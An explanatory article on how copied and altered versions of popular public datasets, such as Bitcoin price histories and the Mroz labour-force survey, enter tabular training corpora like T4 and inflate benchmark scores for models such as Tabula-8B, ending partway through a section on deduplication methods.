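# Copies of popular public datasets in web-scale training data and their effect on benchmark scores

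## What does a benchmark score claim, and how can a copied dataset undermine it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what a machine-learning model can do. Many benchmarks draw their questions from well-known public datasets, such as share-price histories, survey samples and tables from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The web holds many copies of these datasets. Developers train large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) on text and tables collected in bulk from the web, so a model can train on the same questions later used to test it. Researchers use the term contamination for the presence of benchmark data, or of information that gives away its answers, in a model's training data.

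One such dataset lists daily Bitcoin prices from 2014 to 2023. For 27 May 2019, the model receives the date, the trading volume, the opening price ($8,674.07), the day's high ($8,907.17) and low ($8,668.71), and the adjusted close ($8,805.78). It must pick which of four ranges contains the closing price, and the correct range is about $7,698 to $20,297. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) reports that the same row, including the closing price of $8,805.78, appears in the collection of web tables used to train one model.

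### What the score is evidence for

Anyone can look up Bitcoin's closing price on a day in 2019, so having a model estimate it is useful only as a stand-in for questions whose answers aren't readily available. Machine-learning researchers therefore split their data, adjust the model on one part and report its accuracy on the other. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) dates this convention to its adoption by the US defence research agency DARPA in the late 1980s.

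A benchmark score, like an opinion poll, uses a sample to estimate something about a larger group. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes the items in a benchmark as effectively a sample from a much larger set of possible items. If a benchmark holds n randomly drawn questions and the model has seen none of them, its accuracy p on the sample estimates its accuracy on the rest, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. Contamination adds an error that a larger test doesn't reduce, because ten times as many questions, all of them in the training data, would only measure the model's recall more precisely.

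Researchers usually go further and infer an ability from how a model does on the questions. Kearns observes that a model that does well on mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning in general. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test score supports such a claim. Bean and colleagues point out that for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as the answer, so recalling all or part of a stored answer weakens the claim. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 42.6% took at least some of their items from existing benchmarks. They warn that such reuse makes the items more likely to be in the training data already.

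### How a table reaches a language model

Much of the training data comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages on a very large scale and releases the results, and GitHub, a site where programmers store code and data files. In pretraining, a model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in such a corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more probable. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Contamination can enter at either stage.

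*Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt, 2024) describes Tabula-8B, a language model made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict one column of a table from the others. It was fine-tuned on T4, a set of about 4 million tables filtered from TabLib. TabLib is a collection of 627 million tables from GitHub and a 2023 crawl by Common Crawl, described in *TabLib* (Eggert, Huo and colleagues, 2023). Gardner and colleagues present Tabula-8B's results as evidence that a model can transfer what it has learned to tables it has never seen, so it matters whether T4 contains the tables used to test it.

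A language model reads one string of tokens, so each row must first become text. Researchers call this step serialisation. Gardner and colleagues' format begins with an instruction to predict the target column, followed by a list of the possible answers. Short sentences then give the values of the other columns, such as "The Date is 2019-05-27. The Open is 8674.07". The text ends with a question about the target column, the same list of answers, and a marker that closes the input, after which the model writes its answer. In their tests, Gorla and Puduppully put four solved rows from the same dataset before the row to be predicted, to show the model what to do.

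The four price ranges also come from this arrangement. A language model writes tokens and has no natural way to output a point on a continuous scale, so evaluators divide the target column into four ranges, each holding a quarter of its values, and ask the model to choose one. This is quartile classification, although some papers list it under regression, the usual name for predicting a number.

### Records, schemas and altered copies

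A record is one row of a dataset, such as one trading day. The schema is the table's column names, their types and the way its values are coded. For example, the closing price might be a number in a column named "Close". Two tables can contain the same records under different schemas. Gorla and Puduppully found two such versions of a survey of women's participation in the labour force. Both cover the same women, but the benchmark version records the number of children aged 6 to 18 in a column named "kids618", coded as 1 or 0, while the version in T4 names the column "k618" and codes it as "yes" or "no". An altered copy has the same underlying records as the original but differs in schema, ordering, coding or coverage.

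The order of rows and columns in a table usually carries no meaning, and Gardner and colleagues make this part of their definition of tabular data. The Bitcoin table's seven columns can be arranged in 7! = 5,040 orders, all of which hold the same information but serialise into different strings. Renaming a column, rounding a price or putting the newest day first creates further versions. Prose is harder to vary this way, because shuffling the sentences of a news article ruins it and paraphrasing it takes some effort.

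Such changes may have little effect on a model. When Gardner and colleagues shuffled the columns of 32 test datasets, Tabula-8B's accuracy fell only slightly. But that experiment measured ordinary prediction, and recall of a memorised row could be more sensitive to column order.

Software that compares files can be sensitive to small differences between copies. Deduplication removes repeated items from a corpus, and exact deduplication removes only identical ones. To build T4, Gardner and colleagues kept one table for each content hash, a short fingerprint computed from a table's contents. If two GitHub users store the same Bitcoin table, this method removes one copy, but it keeps both if one user has renamed a column. Decontamination is a separate operation in which developers remove training items that match a benchmark, and it also depends on what counts as a match.

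Copies also differ in whether they include the answer. Label exposure occurs when training data contains a test record together with the answer the model must supply, as when the Bitcoin row includes its closing price. Without that price, the same row would expose a model only to the question. *DCR* (2025), a paper on measuring contamination, treats these as separate levels of severity. Label exposure, the more severe of the two, seems to be common. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search tool for very large text corpora, reports that a large majority of the contaminated benchmark entries it found matched on both question and answer.

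Task leakage is contamination in which the training data lacks the test records but contains facts that answer them. For example, if a benchmark asks for the day of the week on which an exercise class took place, any timetable that pairs the date with the day contains the answer. Definitions vary across the literature, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified one. The differences matter in practice because a verbatim copy, a paraphrase, a source document and an online discussion of the benchmark raise scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes.

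### Accuracy and lift

Even an uncontaminated accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how easy the test is. The simplest comparison is with the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. In one dataset on strokes, 94.9% of the test cases share the same answer, so the baseline is 94.9%. Tabula-8B also scored 94.9% there, according to Gorla and Puduppully. Its lift, which is accuracy minus the baseline in percentage points, is therefore zero.

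On the Bitcoin dataset, the baseline is 26.3%, close to the 25% that four equal groups would give. Tabula-8B scored 99.1%, a lift of nearly 73 points. Lift corrects only for some answers being more common than others, so a model that had memorised every row would also show a very high lift.

### Presence, training and effect

Arguments about contamination often conflate three questions: whether the record is in the corpus, whether the model trained on it, and whether that raised the score. A model may not have trained on a record that is in the corpus, and training on it may not have raised the score.

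A successful search can answer the first question. The Bitcoin row is in T4, and anyone with access to the corpus can check. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because T4 has millions of files in about 150 archives, and Gorla and Puduppully looked only for selected names, values and combinations of values. They say their method can show that contamination is present but not that it is absent.

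The second question is about exposure, meaning an occasion on which the model trains on the record. T4 holds roughly 100 billion tokens, and Tabula-8B saw about 8 billion of them. For each table, the software of Gardner and colleagues picked one target column at random from those its rules allowed, and the model was trained to predict only that column. The rules exclude dates as targets, which leaves six candidates in a Bitcoin table with the usual seven columns. If training drew evenly on the corpus, the chance that the model was trained to predict the closing price in a given copy was therefore about 8% divided by six, or one in 75. The chance is higher if the corpus holds several copies, or if we also count the adjusted close, which is the same number on most days. Even then, the model would have been trained to predict which of three to eight price ranges the value fell into, and the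 boundaries of those ranges need not match those in the test.

This estimate covers only fine-tuning. Llama 3 had already trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Meta has not disclosed what they were. They may well have included the same closing prices. If so, pretraining would have trained the model to predict those prices, as it does every other token.

The third question is the hardest because it concerns something that did not happen. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, split it in two. They put labelled test examples into a model's pretraining text and later compared the model's results on these examples with its results on unseen ones. They called it memorisation if the model was better at filling in the labels of the seen examples, and exploitation if it also scored better on those examples in the final task. Memorisation did not guarantee exploitation, and both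 depended on factors such as the learning rate and when the examples appeared in pretraining.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, define score inflation by comparing a contaminated model with one trained identically except for the contamination. Let yᵢ be 1 if the contaminated model answers question i correctly and 0 otherwise, and let yᵢ* be the same measure for the other model. The inflation is the average of yᵢ − yᵢ* over all the questions.

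Suppose a test has 500 questions, 150 of which are in the training data, and the model would have answered 60% of both those 150 and the other 350 correctly without contamination. If contamination raises its accuracy on the 150 to 90%, the overall score rises from 60% to 69%. If the 150 are instead easy questions that the model would have answered correctly anyway, the score does not change. The amount of overlap alone is therefore a poor guide to the size of the inflation. Dropping the contaminated questions does not always correct the score. Wei and colleagues show that when those questions are harder than the rest, the score on the remaining questions overstates the model's ability.

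The Bitcoin row falls between these cases. A day's closing price must lie between its low and high, and on 27 May 2019 both were within the range from $7,698 to $20,297. The adjusted close, which the model also receives, equals the closing price. A model that had not been trained on the row could still answer correctly by comparing a few numbers. Gorla and Puduppully therefore attribute the near-perfect accuracy on such datasets to some combination of memorisation and these numerical shortcuts, but the accuracy figure does not show how much each contributes.

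## How do popular datasets come to exist in so many slightly different copies?

Copying a public table takes a few seconds, and people usually do it for a practical reason. A teacher wants every student to work from the same file. A programmer who publishes an analysis on GitHub stores the data beside the code so the code will run. Many tidy the table first, perhaps by renaming a column or deleting one they don't need, and few write down what they changed. Someone else may then copy the altered version.

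### Routes of copying

Anyone with an account can upload a dataset to Kaggle or to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, even if the same dataset is already there. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) counted such uploads for ISIC, a public archive of skin images that researchers use to train software to recognise melanoma. In May 2024, Hugging Face had 27 datasets explicitly related to ISIC and Kaggle had 640. The original images take up 38 GB, while the Kaggle versions total 2.35 TB, about 62 times as much. Not all of these are plain copies, because some uploaders cropped the images and others added annotations. *Copycats* also reports 350 Kaggle datasets related to BraTS, a collection of brain tumour scans, and 24 uploads of a mammography collection, one of which its uploader described as a backup. Tables are even easier to copy because they are much smaller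 than image collections.

Datasets also spread through software packages. R, a free program for statistics, has thousands of add-on packages, and many include sample data for their examples. The Rdatasets archive republishes 3,485 of these datasets as CSV files, a plain-text format for tables that almost any program can open. An older version of the archive, with 939 datasets, is still on GitHub. A table in an R package can therefore reach the web as part of the package, as a CSV file in the archive, and in every copy of the archive.

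Some rows also appear as ordinary text. Data analysts often work in notebooks, documents that show code together with its output, and tend to print the first few rows of a table to check that it loaded properly. The manual for the Rdatasets package also has this kind of output, showing the first three passengers in a table about the Titanic, including whether each survived. It also prints the first five rows of Iris, a well-known table of flower measurements, in two layouts. A corpus that leaves out data files could still include pages like this one. Rows near the top of a popular file are probably on more web pages than the rest.

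Many versions of the same price history exist because each user downloads the prices from a site such as Yahoo Finance and gets a table that ends on the day of the download. People also copy each other's tables. For example, Hugging Face's *TroveLedger* page shows a user's duplicate of a collection of share prices, with a notice from June 2026 that describes it as an outdated mirror and points to the original.

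### Changes to columns

The dataset on women's participation in the labour force shows how much the columns can differ between copies while the records stay the same. It describes the work of 753 married American women in 1975 and comes from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a household survey run by the University of Michigan. The economist Thomas Mroz used the data in a 1987 paper, and several textbooks and R packages have since adopted them as a teaching example.

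Gorla and Puduppully don't trace the benchmark version or the T4 version to a source, but the column names are good clues. The benchmark version has the same 22 column names, in nearly the same order, as the table in the R package sampleSelection (R Documentation, *U.S. Women's Labor Force Participation*). Another package includes the same table (R Documentation, *Mroz87*). The benchmark version also has an extra column, "Unnamed: 0", which holds the row number. A popular Python tool gives this name to a column without a heading, and R often leaves the heading blank when it saves row numbers. The file therefore probably passed from R to Python on its way to Kaggle.

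The names in the T4 version match those in a different package, carData, whose table has only eight columns. R Documentation's *U.S. Women's Labor-Force Participation* refers readers to textbooks by John Fox and J. Scott Long. Rdatasets republishes data from carData as CSV files, so the table could have reached a web crawl that way.

Row 728 describes a 41-year-old woman with three children aged 6 to 18, so "kids618" in the benchmark and "k618" in T4 are both 3. Her family's income apart from her own earnings is 77.0 in both, under "nwifeinc" in the benchmark and "inc" in T4. The answer column, "lfp", is coded as 0 in the benchmark and "no" in T4. Gorla and Puduppully found that all 753 rows match in this way, including the answers.

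The income column also shows a change of units. The benchmark version gives total family income in dollars, which for this woman is 77,000. Example code in R Documentation's *Labor Force Participation Data* calculates the other income column, in thousands of dollars, as

(family income − hours worked × hourly wage) / 1000.

A copy of the dataset could hold family income, family income minus the woman's own earnings (in thousands of dollars), or both. In row 235, a woman worked 1,640 hours at $3.658 an hour and her family's income was $12,500, so the second figure is about 6.5. Another woman did no paid work, so nothing is subtracted from her family's income and the figure is 77.0.

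Dropping columns can change how hard the task is. The benchmark task is to predict whether each woman was in the labour force, but the data includes the number of hours she worked. In this dataset, being in the labour force essentially means having worked more than zero hours, so the hours column reveals the answer. The row number does too, because the 428 women who worked are listed before the 325 who did not. The carData version has no column for hours, and its wage column contains estimates for the women without jobs. Tabula-8B's 99.6% accuracy on the benchmark version could therefore come from memorising the T4 copy or from reading the hours column.

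At least four more R packages have their own versions of the survey. R Documentation's *Female labor force participation* describes one that accompanies textbooks by Jeffrey Wooldridge. R Documentation's *Labor Force Participation* describes another with carData's column names, numerical answers and an added column for the logarithm of income. The table below compares six packages.

| R package | Answer column | Coding of the answer | Children aged 6 to 18 |
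|---|---|---|---|
| sampleSelection | lfp | 1 or 0 | kids618 |
| carData | lfp | yes or no | k618 |
| AER | participation | yes or no | oldkids |
| npsf | inlf | 1 or 0 | kidsge6 |
| Rchoice | lfp | 1 or 0 | k618 |
| Ecdat | work | two labels, at one time swapped | child618 |

The last row of the table involves an error in Ecdat. According to R Documentation's *Labor Supply Data*, a user named Bruno Rodrigues explained in November 2019 that the package had swapped the dataset's two answer labels. Any copy made with the swapped labels has the wrong answer for all 753 women, and a model that memorised such a copy would do worse on the benchmark.

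### Changes to rows

Copies can also differ in which rows they include. Rdatasets lists Titanic tables with 1,309, 1,313, 1,316 and 2,201 rows, as well as summary tables with 12 and 32 rows that count passengers by group. These tables overlap heavily, but none of the larger ones is a renamed version of another. Row order usually matters less, but it would matter for the labour force survey, because if someone shuffled the women before numbering them, the row number would no longer reveal who had worked.

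Copies of a price history usually differ in their date range. One Tesla file in the benchmark covers 2010 to 2020 and another runs to 28 June 2021, so the second should repeat most of the trading days in the first. The two files can have different correct answers for the same days, because the boundaries of the four price ranges depend on the prices in the file, and adding a year of higher prices moves them up. A price just inside the top range in the shorter file could fall into the range below in the longer one.

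Share splits change the past prices that a dataset records. Tesla's shares closed at $377.49 on 26 June 2017, according to the row that Gorla and Puduppully found in both the benchmark and T4. In August 2020 Tesla split each share into five, and price sites normally divide earlier prices to match. A file downloaded that September would give the 2017 close as about $75.50, and one downloaded after the three-for-one split in 2022 would give about $25.17. A search for 377.49 would find only the first of these copies, although all three record the same trading day.

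### Copies within a single benchmark

Benchmarks built from Kaggle can include several copies of one dataset. Gorla and Puduppully tested Tabula-8B on UniPredict, a collection of 169 Kaggle datasets that other researchers assembled in 2023. They left out four datasets they could not run and reported results for each of the other 165.

Ten of these entries have a majority-class baseline of 65.1%. All ten appear to be the Pima diabetes data, a widely used table of health measurements from women of the Pima people in Arizona. Nine have "diabetes" in their names, misspelled in one case as "diabities", and the tenth is called "review". An eleventh entry, "pimaindiansdiabetescsv", also seems to be a copy, but its baseline is 17.6%, apparently because the column to be predicted is different.

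Other datasets recur too, judging by their names:

| Dataset | Entries | Majority-class baseline | Tabula-8B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 10 | 65.1% | 67.7% to 71.4% |
| Medical insurance costs | 5 | 25.4% to 26.5% | 56.5% to 65.9% |
| Titanic | 4 | 61.6% to 74.9% | 60.0% to 78.6% |
| Tesla share price | 3 | 26.1% to 27.1% | 98.0% to 98.8% |

Together these four datasets account for 22 of the 165 entries, or 13%. The Titanic entry with the 74.9% baseline is a "simplified" version, and its creator must have changed either the rows or the available answers. The ten Pima scores differ by up to 3.7 percentage points, even though the records are probably the same. Small differences between the files could explain this, as could the choice of the four solved examples given to the model before each question.

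Gorla and Puduppully mention that UniPredict includes several versions of the Pima and Titanic data, but they count each entry separately in their averages. The Pima data makes up ten of the 165 entries, or 6.1% of the total weight. If the benchmark included it only once, it would be one of 156 entries, or 0.6%. A model that improved by ten percentage points on the Pima data would raise its overall average by 0.6 points with ten copies and by 0.06 points with one.

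For Tabula-8B, the effect on the overall average is small. Its mean accuracy on all 165 entries is 63.4%, and its mean on the ten Pima entries is 69.1%. Replacing the ten with a single entry at 69.1% gives

(165 × 63.4 − 10 × 69.1 + 69.1) / 156 ≈ 63.1%.

The mean lift instead rises from 14.6 to about 15.2 percentage points, because the lift on the Pima data is only about 4 points.

The effect on the median is more serious. Gorla and Puduppully report a median lift of 2.5 points for the 64 UniPredict tasks with two possible answers. Tabula-8B failed to beat the baseline on 30 of these tasks but beat it on all ten Pima entries. If Pima were counted once, there would be 55 tasks, and the model would still have failed to beat the baseline on 30 of them. More than half the lifts would then be zero or negative, so the median would be too.

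Copies of the same dataset can also end up in both the training and test data of an experiment. To measure how much of Tabula-8B's success with price ranges came from familiarity with that style of answer, Gorla and Puduppully trained a comparison model, Alpaca+Q, on examples from 20 datasets with this kind of task and tested it on the other 26. Four of the five medical insurance entries were among the 20, and the fifth was among the 26. Alpaca+Q scored 83.4% on the fifth, against 65.9% for Tabula-8B and 32.4% for a version of the comparison model without that training. If the five entries contain the same records, as their names and baselines suggest, Alpaca+Q had trained on the test records under other names.

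### Lost provenance

Such repeats would be easier to find if each upload recorded where its data came from. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) checked two popular Kaggle datasets on stroke and diabetes against nine items from a standard reporting checklist for medical prediction models. Neither dataset came with any information on when, where, why or how it was collected, and the researchers could not establish that the patients were real. They found 125 studies that had nevertheless built prediction models from the two datasets, and 86 review articles that cited those models.

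These studies gave conflicting sources for the stroke data. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that two papers referred to clinics in Bangladesh, another to clinical volunteers and another to health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. When Gibson and his colleague Adrian Barnett questioned one paper, its corresponding author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same data. Journals had retracted seven of the articles by July 2026, according to Gibson and Barnett's employer, the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026).

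One of the two datasets Gibson and Barnett examined is known as the stroke prediction dataset, ThePrint reports. UniPredict includes a dataset with that name, though it may not be the same file. Tabula-8B's lift on it was zero. The two datasets Gibson and Barnett examined also contain thousands of duplicated patient observations. Duplicates within a file are a problem even without a web crawl, because a random split can put one copy of a row in the training set and another in the test set.

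Kaggle relies on its users to describe their uploads. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the two datasets broke none of the site's rules and that synthetic data are legitimate for benchmarking, though not as evidence for medical decisions. Barnett pointed out that Kaggle gives rankings and badges to people who upload popular datasets, and that they can put these on a CV. This gives users a reason to upload a well-known dataset again under their own names.

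Kaggle also gives each dataset a usability score, which affects its place in search results. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found problems even in datasets with a perfect score, and they note that an uploader can fill in the provenance field with something as vague as "uses internet sources". Several ISIC copies with about 13,000 downloads lacked the original source or licence information. Another dataset, titled "ACDC lung", contains images of hearts, because two unrelated medical collections share the abbreviation ACDC. An upload named after a different collection of skin images contained pictures from ISIC, so a search for ISIC by name could miss it.

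## How many times does one benchmark record recur in a training corpus?

The number of copies of a dataset on the web is only a rough upper limit on how many times one record appears in a training corpus. A corpus misses some copies, its makers remove some of those they find, and a copy may lack the record. The most complete count is of whole tables rather than single records.

### Whole tables

T4 comes from TabLib. Eggert and colleagues found 627,208,299 tables in TabLib when they counted a table once for every file or web page that contains it, and 201,376,283 when they counted identical tables only once. A distinct table therefore has 3.1 sources on average, and about 68% of the tables in the first count are repeats. They processed TabLib in batches, and merging identical tables only within each batch leaves 459,022,959. About 60% of the repeats can therefore be found only by comparing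 tables across batches.

A few heavily copied tables seem to raise TabLib's average to 3.1, so a typical table probably occurs fewer times than that. Ten tables would have the same average if nine occurred once each and the tenth occurred 22 times. Eggert and colleagues ranked the distinct tables by how often they occur and found a pattern resembling Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. The pattern is similar for GitHub and Common Crawl, but the GitHub curve has more bumps around ranks 50 to 100. Eggert and colleagues suspect that these come from GitHub's built-in copying tools, such as forking, which duplicates a whole project under another user's name.

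Many of the most repeated tables are probably not datasets. Eggert and colleagues describe small web calendars as frequent in Common Crawl and give an example from a Japanese dental clinic's website, which shows the days of June 2023 and links back to April. Any other site with the same calendar and link would produce an identical table, but if the link led to May, the table would be slightly different.

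Benchmark tables usually circulate as CSV files. Almost all the CSV tables in TabLib come from GitHub, which supplied 122.1 million, compared with about 91,000 from Common Crawl. TabLib covers only one Common Crawl release and the main branch of each GitHub project, and it skips GitHub files larger than 1 GB, so the web as a whole must have held more copies than TabLib records.

To build T4, Gardner and colleagues read one copy of each distinct table and then applied filters that kept about 2% of them. One filter requires at least 64 rows, which rules out the calendars. Because identical copies were removed before filtering, any two copies of a dataset in T4 must have differed at that point, but they may be identical now. For example, the filters delete any column that has the same value in every row. If two Bitcoin files differed only because one user had added such a column, both would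 pass the check for identical content, and the filter would then make them the same.

### Single rows

Gardner and colleagues looked for benchmark tables in T4 by comparing column names, which can't show how often a particular row occurs. Gorla and Puduppully searched for individual rows. The table below lists the main matches for which they give a location. In each case, the T4 copy includes the answer.

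| Test record | T4 chunks containing a match |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 27 May 2019 | 0049, 0092, 0097 |
| Bitcoin, 20 April 2021 | 0044, 0057, 0081, 0097 |
| Bitcoin (a second benchmark file), 30 April 2019 | 0097 |
| Netflix, 19 March 2020 | 0045 |
| "Yahoo", 11 September 2018 | 0054 |
| Tesla, 26 June 2017 | 0017 |
| Labour force survey, all 753 women | 0098 |

T4 consists of roughly 150 archives, called chunks, each holding about 27,000 tables on average, so a match in four chunks means at least four matching tables and possibly more. The search could also have missed copies with rounded prices or a different date format. The "Yahoo" file's closing value of 2,887.89 is actually the level of the S&P 500 share index that day, so a search for the name Yahoo would miss most copies.

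The two daily rows from the first Bitcoin file appear together only in chunk 0097. At least six chunks contain Bitcoin prices, but neither day turned up in more than four. If every Bitcoin table in T4 covered all of 2014 to 2023, any chunk with one of the two days would also have the other. Most of the tables therefore probably cover only part of that period.

T4's limit on table length may be one reason. Gardner and colleagues set a maximum of 1,000 rows, and about 30% of the tables have exactly that many, which suggests that the software shortened longer tables instead of discarding them. The Bitcoin file in the benchmark has more than 3,000 rows, so a shortened copy would include less than a third of the days. T4 could therefore contain a dozen copies of a popular price history, with a given trading day appearing in only three or four of them. The labour force survey has 753 rows and fits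 whole, which is consistent with all of its rows turning up in a single chunk.

In an appendix, Gorla and Puduppully write that a single record "may appear in dozens of T4 tables". They document matches in at most four chunks for any one record, but the true number of tables could be higher because their search was not exhaustive and a chunk can hold several matching tables. For the best-documented row to appear in 24 tables, though, its four chunks would have to hold an average of six each, or the search would have to have missed many. They chose their records from the datasets on which Tabula-8B scored highest, so the counts may be quite different for the benchmark's other datasets, most of which nobody has searched for row by row.

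Facts that reveal an answer can recur far more often than the test records themselves. One benchmark dataset lists exercise classes from the fitness company Peloton, and the task is to name the day of the week. Gorla and Puduppully found none of the Peloton records they searched for, but they found 844 rows that pair one of the test dates, 30 November 2021, with "Tuesday". The rows span 24 chunks, but 637 of them come from power-grid monitoring, where a single table can have many readings for the same day. The number of rows is therefore a poor measure of how many separate tables contain the fact.

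### Questions in text corpora

For benchmarks made of text, most published figures give the share of questions that occur in a corpus at all, which is a different quantity from the number of copies. *Infini-gram mini* takes each 50-character stretch of a question, starting at every word in turn, and looks for it in the corpus. The score for a question is

η = stretches found at least once / all stretches.

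A question counts as "dirty" if η is at least 80% and "suspicious" if it is between 20% and 80%. For reading tests, the search uses the passage instead of the question. A question that occurs on a thousand pages gets the same score as one that occurs on a single page. The matching stretches of a question can also come from different pages, although this is unlikely to matter much when nearly all of the question matches.

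Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a website, lists current contamination rates for 24 benchmarks in six Common Crawl releases from the first half of 2025. Adding a benchmark's rates across releases gives a rough count of copies. If 10% of its questions are dirty in one release and 20% in another, each question is dirty in an average of 0.3 releases. The last column below gives the sum for all six.

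| Benchmark | Content | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average number of releases per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 9.0% | 13.5% | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 0.7% | 74.2% | 0.95 |
| MGSM | 250 GSM8K problems, with translations | 0.8% | 72.8% | 1.22 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths problems | 3.3% | 40.0% | 1.13 |
| SQuAD | Passages with questions | 1.5% | 33.0% | 0.58 |
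| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A corpus that combined all six releases would therefore contain each AIME problem at least once on average. These figures are minimums, because multiple copies within one release count only once. They are also averages, and the counts vary widely between questions, many of which may not occur in any release.

The rate for GSM8K varied especially widely, from 0.7% in one release to 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. Hundreds of separate pages are unlikely to appear and disappear together, so the most likely cause is one page, or a few, containing most of the test set. The rate for MGSM, which reuses GSM8K problems, also rose to 72.8% in the release where GSM8K's was 74.2%. In an earlier release, the rates were 6.9% of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and 35.6% of MGSM's 250, or about 90 problems in each case. A single page with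 90 of the shared problems would explain both rates.

By contrast, MMLU's rate stayed between 9.0% and 13.5% in all six releases, which suggests that its questions are scattered over many pages and each release picks up a similar share. Two benchmarks can therefore have the same average rate even if one benchmark's rate in each release depends on whether Common Crawl captured a particular page.

Common Crawl also recaptures pages, so a corpus built from several releases can contain the same page several times. According to *Infini-gram mini*, the whole archive is about 1 petabyte, roughly a hundred times the size of one early 2025 release. A page that stayed online for years could be in the archive dozens of times. However, the sudden drop in the GSM8K rate suggests that Common Crawl does not capture every page each time. The number of repeats that reach a model depends on whether its developers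 check for duplicates across releases or only within each one.

Infini-gram mini reports higher rates for DCLM-baseline, a training corpus filtered from many years of Common Crawl, where 28.4% of MMLU questions and 40.1% of SQuAD passages are dirty. Pooling releases may be part of the reason. The filter may also have contributed, if it favours pages that contain questions and answers.

### From presence to exposure

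Tabula-8B trained on only about 8% of T4's tokens, and Gardner and colleagues note that it saw each distinct table at most once. If training drew tables uniformly at random, it had an 8% chance of reaching any given copy of a row and a 92% chance of missing it. The chance of reaching at least one of k copies is then

1 − 0.92^k.

By this calculation, the chance that Tabula-8B trained on a record is 8% if the record has one copy, 28% if it has four and 86% if it has 24, the smallest number that could be called dozens.

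Even training on a row may not have taught the model the answer, because the closing price was only one of six possible target columns. When the software chose another column, the model received the price as input but was not trained to predict it. For a single copy, this lowers the chance from 8% to the one in 75 (1.3%) estimated earlier. The table below extends the calculation to several copies.

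| Copies of the row in T4 | Trained on at least one | Trained on at least two | Trained to predict the closing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 22% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 28% | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| 24 | 86% | 58% | 28% |

Gorla and Puduppully write that Tabula-8B encountered the same labelled Bitcoin examples several times during training. Their evidence shows only that T4 contains several copies of the examples. With the three or four copies they document, the chance that Tabula-8B trained on the same row more than once is below 4%. The chance would exceed 50% only if T4 contained about two dozen copies.

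Gorla and Puduppully also conclude from the 753 matches for the labour force survey that the model saw every test example with its answer. But if T4 has only the one copy they found, there is about a 92% chance that the model never trained on it. Even if it did, it may have been trained to predict a different column. When a table has both categorical and numerical candidates, the software picks a categorical target 90% of the time. The T4 copy appears to have three categorical columns, which record whether the woman was in the labour force, whether she had attended college and whether her husband had. Each would have a 30% chance of being the target, so the chance that Tabula-8B trained to predict labour force participation from this copy is about 8% × 30%, or 2.4%.

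All these figures may be too high, because Gardner and colleagues also describe the training in rows, which imply a smaller share. The model trained for 40,000 steps of roughly 600 rows each, or about 24 million of T4's more than 2.1 billion rows, a share of about 1.1%. The share based on tokens is larger because a row took up about 330 tokens in training but counts for only 48 in T4's total. The training text includes an instruction and two lists of possible answers for every row, which may explain some of the gap. At 1.1%, the chance of training on at least one of four copies falls from 28% to about 4%, and for 24 copies it falls from 86% to about 24%.

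The calculation also assumes that the copies' chances are independent. This would fail if the training software read T4 one chunk at a time, since all the tables in a chunk would then tend to be used or skipped together. Three of the Bitcoin rows in the list of matches are in chunk 0097, so reading that chunk could have exposed the model to all three. The number of copies is also uncertain, because the count treats each matching chunk as one table. The closing price has a one-in-six chance of being the target only if every candidate column is numerical. If someone had added a day-of-the-week column, the software would usually have chosen that as the target, and the closing price's chance would have dropped to one in 60.

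None of this covers Llama 3's pretraining, where nobody outside Meta can count the copies. Tabula-8B's fine-tuning is easier to check, because Gardner and colleagues released T4 and their training code. Someone who could reproduce the order in which the software read the data could list the tables the model was fine-tuned on and the target column in each.

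## Why does deduplication miss altered copies?

Content hashing misses copies that differ even slightly. Gardner and colleagues used it to remove identical tables from T4 and write that each dataset should therefore appear at most once, but at least four T4 tables contain the same day of Bitcoin prices. Other methods can match copies despite some differences, but each method tolerates different ones, and the more lenient methods also flag unrelated tables.

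Suppose a gym keeps a table with columns for each member's age, town, visits last month and monthly fee, and a final column for whether the member renewed. Someone copies the table, reorders the columns, renames three of them and records renewal as "yes" instead of 1.

| Version | First column | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | age: 41 | town: Leeds | visits: 7 | fee: 38.50 | renewed: 1 |
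| Altered copy | visits: 7 | member_age: 41 | monthly_fee: 38.5 | city: Leeds | renewed: yes |

In the sentence format that Tabula-8B takes as input, the original becomes "The age is 41. The town is Leeds. The visits is 7. The fee is 38.50. The renewed is 1." Both versions have 20 words in this format.

### Fingerprints of tables and rows

With content hashing, a single changed character almost always gives a table a different fingerprint. Dropping the final zero from 38.50 would be enough to hide the copy of the gym table. Tables that do share a fingerprint are almost certainly identical.

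Row hashing fingerprints each row, so it can find a copy with missing or reordered rows. *FlexTab* (2026), a paper on a prediction model for tables, describes a version that ignores column names and column order. A program can do this by, for example, sorting the cells in each row before hashing them. A search of about 300,000 pretraining tables with this method found 8 of the 158 evaluation tables.

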